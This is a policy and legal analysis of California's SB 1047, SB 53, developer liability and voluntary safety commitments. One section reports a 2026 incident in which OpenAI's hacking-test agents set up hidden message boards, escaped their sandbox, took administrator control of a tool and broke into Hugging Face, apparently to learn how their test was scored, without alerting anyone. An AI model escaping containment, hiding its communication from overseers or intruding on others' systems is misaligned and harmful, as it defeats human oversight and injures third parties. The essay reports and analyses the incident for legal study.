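Anthropic (2024) accepted part of the tool argument in its letter of July 23. It wrote that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer "realistically has no ability to prevent this misuse". But it argued that AI systems are different because they are intelligent, and developers can in principle train them not to take part in destruction. It concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

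Anthropic made this argument while opposing the July text. It wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. In the grid case, the developer would share liability if its plan had a gap, such as no testing for cyberattacks, and filling that gap would probably have stopped the criminal. It would not be liable for a fault unrelated to the attack.

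The laptop comparison identifies the right difference, but being able to prevent misuse "in principle" doesn't create a duty to do so unless the precaution is also acceptable. A laptop manufacturer could also do something about terrorism by installing software that watches what owners type and reports them to the police, but most people would object to such a laptop.

An engineer who protects a power grid needs to know how someone might attack it, and may ask a model the same questions as a criminal. If the model refuses to answer them both, it hinders the engineer's work as well as the attack. The criminal can also split the plan into twenty questions that each look harmless. Monitoring the whole account might reveal the pattern, but it brings back some of the privacy problem.

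Still, a developer that runs the model itself has many more ways to limit misuse than a laptop manufacturer. It can, for example, offer detailed help to electricity companies whose identity it has checked and refuse the same help to strangers. It has less control over a downloaded copy, which is closer to a laptop in this respect.

### Cars, search engines and medicines

Supporters preferred to compare AI with industries that governments already regulate for safety, such as cars, aircraft and medicines. Bengio (2024) called safety regulation common sense for any industry that makes potentially dangerous products, and mentioned cars, electrical appliances and building codes. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, asked why AI companies should get a free pass "when we don't do that for anyone else", although the gun industry is a counterexample.

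These comparisons are good evidence that a duty to test needn't destroy an industry. They are weaker evidence about crime, because rules for cars and aircraft mostly deal with accidents. Wiener ran into the same problem in an interview with Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox. Asked about the objection that the bill was like making engine makers liable for car crashes, he replied that they already are if a negligent engine design contributed to the crash. That is correct, but in the grid case the model worked as the criminal intended. A closer comparison is a driver deliberately running somebody over, and the engine maker usually isn't liable for that.

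Piper's earlier article, *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (2024), says that someone who sells an unusually dangerous car without testing it will probably have to pay if it kills people, but someone who builds a search engine that puts instructions for mass murder at the top of its results probably won't. The grid case resembles the search engine case in that the criminal wanted information. But a search engine mostly links to pages that other people wrote, which Section 230 protects, while a model writes its own answer. Calvin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that software companies wrongly generalise from Section 230 and assume that nobody can ever sue them.

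Medicines are a better comparison than cars, because some of the rules for them target deliberate misuse. American companies that distribute opioids must watch for suspicious orders and report them. The law allows the sale of these drugs because they are useful, and requires the monitoring because some of them will predictably be diverted to addicts.

Opponents replied that the state should regulate harmful uses. Daniel Jeffries, the chief executive of an AI startup, said in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that "the practical legislation is on the use cases". A startup founder answered in the Los Angeles Times (2024) that cyberattacks are already illegal, and that the bill would add a way to prevent them. This answer is persuasive for the grid attack, because another law against hacking would do little to deter someone who expects to escape. It is less persuasive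 when a bank or an employer misuses AI, because the state can identify and fine them.

### Comparing the cases

The table adds a bank account, which has more in common with a rented model than most of the examples in the debate.

| Product | Is serious crime foreseeable? | Control after sale | Ability to prevent misuse | Range of uses | Main cost of precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | Only vaguely | None | Almost none | Very wide | A much less useful motor |
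| Laptop | Yes | Little | Low without spying | Very wide | Privacy |
| Car | Yes, but accidents are far more common | Little | Low for deliberate attacks | Narrow | Money and convenience |
| Opioid medicine | Yes | Some, through distributors | Moderate | Narrow | Delays for patients |
| Gun | Yes | None | Some, by checking buyers | Narrow | Limits on lawful buyers |
| Bank account | Yes | Continuous | Moderate | Very wide | Staff, privacy and false alarms |
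| Rented AI model | Yes | Continuous | Moderate but uncertain | Very wide | Testing, privacy and refused requests |

Banks serve almost everyone, and most of their customers are honest. American law still requires them to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. So a very wide range of uses, which is central to Ng's argument, doesn't by itself rule out a duty to look for misuse. It does make precautions more burdensome, because each one affects many people who have done nothing wrong.

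A company may have a duty to guard against crime without having to compensate every victim, though the debate often treated these as one question. If a bank breaks the federal reporting rules, for example, the government can penalise it, but fraud victims generally can't sue it for that alone. SB 1047 was partly similar. Only the Attorney General could sue a developer under its safety rules, but could seek damages as well as penalties.

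To judge the developer, a court would need to know how often a safeguard would have stopped the criminal and how many honest users it would have turned away. Someone has to test the model to find out, because analogies with motors and medicines can't supply those numbers. Suppose that better monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a $600 million attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent an average of $3 million of damage a year, which would justify spending $1 million a year on it but not $10 million. If it also blocked thousands of engineers from doing useful security work, even $1 million might be too much.

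## Ordinary negligence law or a new burden? California's 2026 suit against OpenAI

When opponents complained that SB 1047 would expose developers to lawsuits, Wiener replied that existing law already did. In the letter of July 1, 2024, he argued that the bill was much narrower than ordinary tort law, the rules under which people sue over wrongful injuries. Almost anyone who is harmed can bring a tort suit against a developer of any size. Under the bill, he wrote, only the Attorney General could sue, and only after a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. Andreessen Horowitz answered in August that ordinary liability has limits too. Companies divide risk by contract, and a rule about purely economic losses blocks many negligence suits.

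In 2024 both sides had to argue from hypothetical cases. A real case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model could hack. It ran the tests without the filters it uses to stop its public models from carrying out dangerous cyber activity. The agents should have been able to reach the internet only through an internal copy of one software tool.

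Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the chronology that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, gave in an earlier lawsuit. LASST drew much of it from two reports published on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and one by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In LASST's account, the agents turned an internal tool into a hidden message board. By May 26 they had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet, and on June 26 they took administrator control of it. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7, and agents quickly built a new message board. On July 10 and 11 they used leaked credentials and a malicious upload to get into Hugging Face's servers, gaining administrator access within 13 hours of first getting in.

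METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents described the conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", but none of them tried to alert a human. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

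### Would a negligence suit succeed?

Hugging Face had not sued by the end of September, and LASST's founder gave that as a reason for going ahead without it. California Civil Code section 1714(a) makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. If Hugging Face did sue OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

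Duty is the easiest element to establish. Section 1714(a) creates a general duty of care, and courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. Choi (2024) notes in the Lawfare essay *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that defendants in most negligence cases don't contest duty. A company that tests autonomous hacking software plainly owes some care to the owners of computers outside the company.

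Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. Lawyers often explain it with a formula from the federal judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Someone is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. California juries get no formula. They have to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, but the lawyers in front of them argue about the same three quantities.

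Removing the filters wasn't careless in itself, because a developer can't find out what a model can do if the model refuses to try. SB 1047 would have pushed developers towards this kind of testing. The decision to restart on July 7 is harder to defend. Suppose, hypothetically, that spending another month rebuilding the test environment would have cost $3 million, and that a further escape would do $25 million of damage. If the chance of an escape was 20 percent, the expected damage was $5 million and OpenAI should have waited. At 10 percent, it was $2.5 million and the restart was defensible. The answer would therefore depend largely on what OpenAI's staff knew on July 7 about how the agents had got out.

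OpenAI says that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Courts have been wary of that kind of defence since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radio receivers and missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers, but Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". That reasoning applies only if a precaution is available. Radios were cheap and worked, whereas perhaps nobody can yet build a test environment that reliably holds hundreds of skilled hacking agents, although a company that can't build one can still postpone the test.

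Choi would give industry practice more weight. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by "customary care", which makes them liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better while methods are changing so fast. OpenAI's argument would be much stronger under it, at least if other labs ran similar tests with similar containment. Choi adds that customary care would still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices.

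To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had taken proper care, and that this general kind of harm was foreseeable. An escape from a hacking test is highly foreseeable. OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own, because Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Choi had already found that argument unpersuasive in 2024, since the developer remains responsible for sending out a volatile system without proper controls. OpenAI could still point to the leaked credentials to argue that Hugging Face was partly to blame. If a jury put Hugging Face's share of the blame at 20 percent, the company would recover only 80 percent of its losses.

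The claim might fail on the element of damage. Choi writes that risky conduct alone is not actionable, so the agents' earlier escapes would not support a suit by anyone they hadn't injured. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from bodily injury or property damage. Hugging Face's losses are probably mostly staff time, replaced credentials and perhaps some lost business.

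### How far Andreessen Horowitz's answer goes

California's Supreme Court applied the economic-loss rule in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). A homeowner claimed that the bank had carelessly handled applications to change loan terms. The court held that the bank owed no duty in negligence, because the claim arose from the loan contract and the homeowner had lost only money. The rule can also bar claims by people who have no contract with the defendant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the court rejected claims by local businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from the neighbourhood.

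Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that Wiener had described existing liability too broadly. His phrase "anyone who suffers harm" includes many people who cannot recover damages under the rule. But the rule gives developers little protection from liability for the events that SB 1047 addressed. A biological weapon causes bodily injury, and an attack that wrecks a transformer damages property. The main exception would be a cyberattack that caused only financial losses, such as one that stopped a payment network for a week and cost businesses $500 million.

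The firm's point about contracts applies more narrowly, to claims by a developer's own customers. Terms of service can limit those claims, and California courts will often enforce such limits against a business, though not to excuse fraud or gross negligence. OpenAI could hardly rely on its customer terms against a company that its agents had broken into.

Hugging Face also has a way around the economic-loss rule, because California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer system sue for the cost of checking it after an intrusion. But the intruder must have acted "knowingly", and OpenAI says it didn't know. Section 1714.46 stops a company from blaming its AI, but it doesn't obviously satisfy another statute's knowledge requirement.

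### What California alleged

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court, but not for negligence. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two much older bodies of law. Vinyas (2026) breaks down the claims in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

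One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges fraud because OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under close watch in secure environments, and because agents used stolen or falsified credentials to get into other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by building highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. The other claim is public nuisance, a wrong that interferes with a considerable number of people. The state argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone with a device on the internet.

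Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew. The state says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and broke its internal policies. It also says the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and complains that he received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

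OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested the allegations.

The state wants an injunction against the unfair practices, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money and profits, and civil penalties. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson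 & Johnson owing about $302 million under the state's consumer laws for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because each misleading communication counted separately. If the judge here counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, the penalties could be very large.

Public nuisance is the less predictable claim, though it has worked against manufacturers in California before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. Lead paint stays on the wall, so a judge can order its removal, but an order to stop endangering the internet needs more detail. Vinyas calls the injunction California requests somewhat underspecified.

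The unfairness claim matters most to the argument about SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The state is now asking a judge to find a similar duty in a general statute about business practices. If the judge agrees, Wiener's view that developers already carried most of this liability will be much more convincing. If not, the bill would have filled a gap in the law.

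### Other attempts to use existing law

LASST sued OpenAI on September 29. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. It doesn't ask for damages. LASST relies on the computer crime statute but sues under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over a practice that another law forbids.

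To do this, LASST must have suffered a loss of its own, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the break-in. There is precedent for this argument. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna under the same law because the association had diverted staff time to deal with Aetna's policy. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

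A November 12 suit goes further, with four nonprofits seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over catastrophes that have not happened yet as well as incidents that have. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports doubts among lawyers about whether anyone can sue to stop such a disaster in advance. The judge would have to decide how much danger is too much and what the five companies should do about it. SB 53 offers limited help, since it defines catastrophic risk but mostly lets large developers choose their own precautions. SB 1047 would also have given the judge two rules to apply, one requiring developers to take reasonable care and another banning them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

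### What SB 1047 would have changed on the same facts

This section assumes that the research model was a covered model. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but a leading lab's newest model in 2026 very probably exceeded both of the bill's thresholds.

The bill's central duties fit this incident poorly. A developer had to assess a model and put safeguards in place before using it for anything beyond training, legal compliance or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating the model. The state could have replied that a hacking test in a leaky environment is not reasonable evaluation, a decent argument that depends heavily on the meaning of "reasonable". The security duty mainly covered people who steal or misuse a model and did not specifically address a model that breaks out. The shutdown duty required an ability to switch the agents off, which was of little use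 while nobody knew they were attacking Hugging Face.

Nor was the break-in a critical harm. It killed nobody, and nothing known about it suggests damage near $500 million.

The bill's documentation requirements would probably have made more difference. OpenAI would have had to write a safety and security protocol with concrete requirements and then follow it. SB 53 already does part of this, since it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they don't. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its framework, breaking them would already have violated SB 53. SB 1047 would also have required an outside auditor to check compliance during 2026, though a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that arose in May.

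SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a critical failure of its controls within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had occurred. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5. If its staff understood by then that agents had seized the tool and reached the internet, a report would have been due by July 8, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. SB 53 generally allows developers 15 days to report the incidents it covers. OpenAI could have objected that the failure did not demonstrably increase the risk of a *critical* harm, as SB 1047's definition required. Even with a prompt report, the Attorney General's office would have needed to act very fast to prevent any harm. But it would have had an official account of the problem in July. Instead, it sent a subpoena in September and was still complaining about the answers in November.

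### Existing law and the bill compared

The table separates negligence law from the laws California used in 2026 because the two differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from SB 1047.

| Matter | Negligence | Unfair competition and public nuisance | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Whoever suffered the injury | The Attorney General, other public lawyers and some private parties with a loss of their own | The Attorney General |
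| When | After an injury | Before or after an injury | After a violation, even without injury |
| Which harm | Mostly bodily injury and property damage | Deception, other unlawful or unfair practices, interference with many people | Duties aim at critical harm; penalties also reach smaller harm |
| Standard | Reasonable care | No deceptive, unlawful or unfair practice; no unreasonable interference | Reasonable care, plus specific duties |
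| Paperwork | None | None | Protocol, test records, compliance statements, incident reports |
| Audits | None | None, unless a court orders them | Every year |
| Injunctions | Rare | A main remedy | Available |
| Penalties | None, but punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud | Up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| Contract waivers | Often valid between businesses for ordinary carelessness | Cannot stop the state from suing | Void if they waive or shift liability under the bill |
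| Affiliated companies | Separate, unless a court finds the separation a sham or unjust | The same | Jointly liable if they arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably |

In the last column, the bill looks narrower than negligence law in some rows and wider in others. Wiener's comparison also left out that the bill would have added its duties to existing law. A developer would have faced the new kind of suit as well as the existing ones, so its total exposure could only have risen.

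The first row also needs a qualification. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill itself, but the Unfair Competition Law allows suits based on violations of other statutes, as LASST's case shows, and the final text did not plainly rule out using SB 1047 this way. A private party that had lost money because a developer skipped its audit might have tried such a suit. In an ordinary negligence suit, California's rules of evidence also let a judge presume carelessness from the breach of a safety statute, if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury. After a catastrophe, the victims' lawyers would have searched the developer's published protocol for evidence.

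### Only after a catastrophe?

The bill as it stood that summer allowed civil penalties for any violation from 2026, with or without harm, so Wiener was wrong to say that suits would follow only a catastrophe. The August amendments brought the bill closer to his description but did not make it fully accurate.

Section 22606, the enforcement section of the final text, set no minimum for the injury, damage or theft that could lead to a civil penalty, and an imminent threat to public safety could lead to one without any harm. For example, a thief might copy the weights of a model that cost $167 million to train from a developer's badly protected server, then use the model to steal $2 million from a hospital. The theft would fall far short of a critical harm, but because the developer's violation led to it, the developer could owe a penalty of nearly $17 million.

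The same section would probably have applied to Hugging Face if the state had first proved a violation, since the agents obtained confidential data and credentials. The bill also did not require harm for an injunction. Wiener would have been accurate to say that the developer's duties concerned catastrophes, but that lawsuits could come earlier and over much less.

Opponents can fairly hold this against Wiener, but it is a weak reason to reject the section. The 2026 suit followed an incident that did modest damage by the bill's standards, and few people would say the state should have waited for $500 million of damage before suing.

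### Is negligence the right tool?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has argued with various co-authors that developers already face substantial liability under tort law, especially if they fall behind the safety practices of the best companies in their industry. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey also stress that the extent of this liability is uncertain, because courts have decided few relevant cases and the law varies between states. This partly supports Wiener's claim, since the liability exists, but developers can't tell how large it is. A company that can't predict a penalty may not change its behaviour much to avoid it.

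In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil of Touro University's law school goes well beyond negligence and argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. In negligence suits, courts tend to examine one missing precaution at a time, and rarely consider whether the company should have built or deployed the system at all. Negligence is also hard to prove if nobody knows what a safe method would look like, which may well be true of containing agents. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove anything about the decision of July 7.

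Weil's second proposal deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. A practice might carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that does $5 million of damage. The catastrophe represents an expected loss of $10 million, but the company would go bankrupt long before paying $1 trillion, so it has little financial reason to prevent it. Weil would have courts add punitive damages when the smaller accident happens. In this example they would be $100 million, because a 1 in 10 chance of paying that sum also costs the company $10 million on average.

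The worry behind this has some basis. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the nonprofits' suit, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But the legal obstacles are serious. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, a rule that SB 1047 kept. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the ordinary damages, and in this example they are twenty times as large.

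Choi had a different objection to strict liability. Strict liability works well if developers know how to prevent harm and need a push to do it, but if they don't know how, it simply makes them pay. Choi preferred to focus on the conduct of the people who build AI and saw the bill's duty of reasonable care as a step in that direction, but noted that courts could hear negligence claims without it.

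Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, doubts that tort law is a good way to make AI policy. He argues that it lets a judge and jury with no technical training set a standard for the whole industry based on one accident, perhaps years after it happened. In 2025, Ball proposed that government-approved private bodies certify developers that meet those bodies' safety standards. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse. It isn't clear that this protection would cover the Hugging Face attack, since no customer was involved.

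Ball's criticism applies more strongly to ordinary negligence than to SB 1047. Under the bill, developers would have known in advance that they had to write a plan, test, report and submit to an audit. Courts would still have had to interpret "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", and on those points developers would have been no better off than under the common law. Arguably they would have been worse off, since the Attorney General could have asked a court to settle the question before anyone was hurt.

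### Which duties were new

The duty to take reasonable care restated existing law, at least for physical harm. So did the instruction to compare a developer with its competitors without treating the comparison as conclusive, which is roughly the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. A developer whose carelessness injured someone could already be liable for damages, and the Unfair Competition Law already allowed injunctions before any injury. When Anthropic objected to such injunctions in 2024, it was therefore objecting to a power that the state already partly had.

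The ban on release falls between ordinary negligence law and a new burden. Negligence law makes a company pay afterwards if a release was careless, but it never forbids the release. SB 1047 would have turned the same judgement about risk into a prohibition that the state could enforce in advance.

The new burden was mostly administrative. No general law in 2024 required an AI developer to publish a safety plan, keep repeatable test records, hire auditors, certify compliance, report incidents or maintain a shutdown capability. SB 53 has since introduced some of these duties, including a published safety plan and incident reports, but not audits. State law also didn't require cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Penalties tied to training costs were new, and the rules on waivers and affiliated companies went further than existing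 law. The bill would also have extended whistleblower protection to employees who reported a severe risk even if their employer had broken no law.

Wiener's defense of the standard of care was strong, but his claim that the bill as a whole was narrower than the law that already applied to developers was weak. The bill would mostly have given the public and the Attorney General more information, which California lacked on the facts of July 2026.

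## Did the bill only make promises binding? The Seoul commitments beside its text

Companies had already promised to provide some of the information that SB 1047 would have required. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter and endorsed Lofgren's warning that companies might leave the state or withhold models from it. Wiener answered on his Senate website that the bill only asked large AI labs to do the catastrophic risk testing they had already committed to do. Ten days earlier, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he had told Lofgren that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments".

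### Two sets of promises and the bill

The first promises came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers only models more powerful than a company's best existing model. It also states that the companies intend to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, so the signatories expected law to replace them at some point.

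The second set came out of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included all seven of the first White House signatories, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. The companies promised to publish written plans for managing severe risks, called safety frameworks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also endorsed the eight White House commitments as current best practice.

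In the table, "firm" means the companies said they would do something, without a qualifying phrase such as "work toward". Neither set of promises carried a penalty.

| Duty | White House, 2023 (7 companies, then 15) | Seoul, 2024 (16 companies) | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Firm for major releases, by staff and outsiders | Firm, with outside tests "as appropriate" | Required before release or in-house use, with repeatable records |
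| Risk limits | None | Firm, but each company sets its own | One legal limit, an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Security | Firm, for unreleased weights | Firm, for unreleased weights | Reasonable protection, even against well-funded attackers |
| Publication | Firm: a report on each significant release | Firm: a framework, and how the company applies it, with exceptions | Redacted protocol and audit report |
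| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Incident reports | "Work toward" sharing information | The same | To the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| Shutdown | None | None | Required for copies the developer controls |
| Refusal to release | None | Firm "in the extreme" | Required if an unreasonable risk remains |

Wiener's reply to OpenAI was accurate, because it mentioned only testing. His letter to Lofgren added that developers would have to take reasonable steps against any dangers they found, which companies had also promised in the Seoul commitments. But the bill also required audits, incident reports by a deadline and the ability to shut a model down, which the companies had not promised. A company could have kept all its promises and still had honest reasons to oppose those requirements.

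The promises went further than the bill in two ways. The White House signatories agreed to publish the results of their safety tests, whereas SB 1047 would have let a developer keep its test records private unless the state asked for them. The Seoul companies promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their limits, while SB 1047 never prohibited training.

Even where the duties match, the bill would have changed who judges compliance. Under the Seoul text, a company chooses its own limit and decides whether a model exceeds it. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General challenge the company's judgment in court.

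### The case for codifying the promises

In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic called the bill's protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a startup called Magic. It added that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in an August letter that under the voluntary system, some companies had no policy, others had been vague about theirs, and the public could not check whether any of them followed their plans. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from May 2024, likewise judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had partly done what the Seoul text asked and that the others had done little.

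Anthropic also wrote that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results. This was an overstatement, because California's Unfair Competition Law already prohibited deceptive business practices. The bill's own rule was weak. Section 22607 of the final text banned false or misleading statements about a protocol only if they broke another state law. The bill would have helped mainly by requiring a detailed public document, since a lie about a specific procedure is easier to prove than a lie about "taking safety seriously".

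There was already some evidence of broken promises. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

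Competition makes promises harder to keep. Suppose two rivals each have a model that needs two more months of testing. If both wait, each loses $20 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $200 million because its customers go to the other. Even if both want to finish testing, each has a strong reason to release early if it doubts that the other will wait. A law that applies to both removes much of that doubt, but it does nothing about a rival it doesn't cover.

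### The case for leaving them voluntary

Anthropic's July letter also contains the best argument against turning the promises into law. The company's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that strict rules might lock the industry into poor practices. A company that finds one of its tests useless can quickly replace a voluntary promise, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute. There is a separate dispute over whether the tests were good enough to support legal duties.

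This objection was stronger against the July text than against the final one, which let the developer choose its own tests and change its protocol at any time, as long as it published any material change within 30 days.

A legal duty might also lead companies to promise less in their protocols. Suppose one developer promises "suitable tests before release" and another promises eleven named tests. If the first runs three tests and the second runs ten, only the second has broken its word, although it was far more careful. A good lawyer would advise the second company to adopt the first's vaguer wording. The second company might also have given a plaintiff more evidence to use against it.

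SB 1047's requirement that protocols be checkable would have reduced the incentive to be vague, since a protocol that promised only "suitable tests" would probably have failed it. But a company could still have kept its more ambitious plans out of the protocol and in internal documents.

### What companies did with their promises

At least ten of the 16 Seoul companies had published a framework by the Paris summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. That is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, though as many as six companies had not published one. xAI's was only a draft, which the company said it would finish within three months but took six to complete.

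The frameworks also resembled one another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a shared approach in which developers name dangerous abilities, test models for them, and strengthen security and safeguards as a model gets close to having them. Opponents can fairly say that companies adopted this approach without SB 1047.

Keeping to the plans proved harder. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't first ensure adequate safeguards. It said that stopping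 would achieve little while competitors carried on.

These changes didn't clearly break the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they publicly explained why. Some of the changes may have been improvements, and Anthropic had warned in 2024 that its policy would need revising. But OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's explanation both refer to competitors, and the bill's supporters had predicted this competitive pressure. Anthropic's case is especially telling because it had pioneered these policies and argued for them more than most of its rivals.

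Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its first safety information about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a report on it six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. That was a reasonable reading of the White House text, since OpenAI already had more powerful models. The two delays are harder to excuse, but the text set no deadline for reports, so they breached its purpose more clearly than its wording.

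SB 1047 would not have solved this problem directly, because it didn't require a public report on each model. California's next law on the subject required such a report by a set deadline.

### SB 53's first year

Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' promises into law. His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. This description fits SB 53 better than it would have fit SB 1047.

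Since January 2026, a large developer has had to publish a framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model. A developer that released a covered model six weeks before its report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), while amending the bill, lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

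A company that earns $500 million a year takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, so a penalty of that size is a weak deterrent alone. But SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in that it allows penalties for failing to publish a document or follow a framework even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047's final text allowed civil penalties on developers only for harm or imminent danger.

SB 53 has produced documents, but it has also given some support to the worry about cautious drafting. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its more ambitious policy voluntary. This was sensible legal planning, but it also meant that the policy Anthropic rewrote two months later was separate from the document it had written to satisfy the law.

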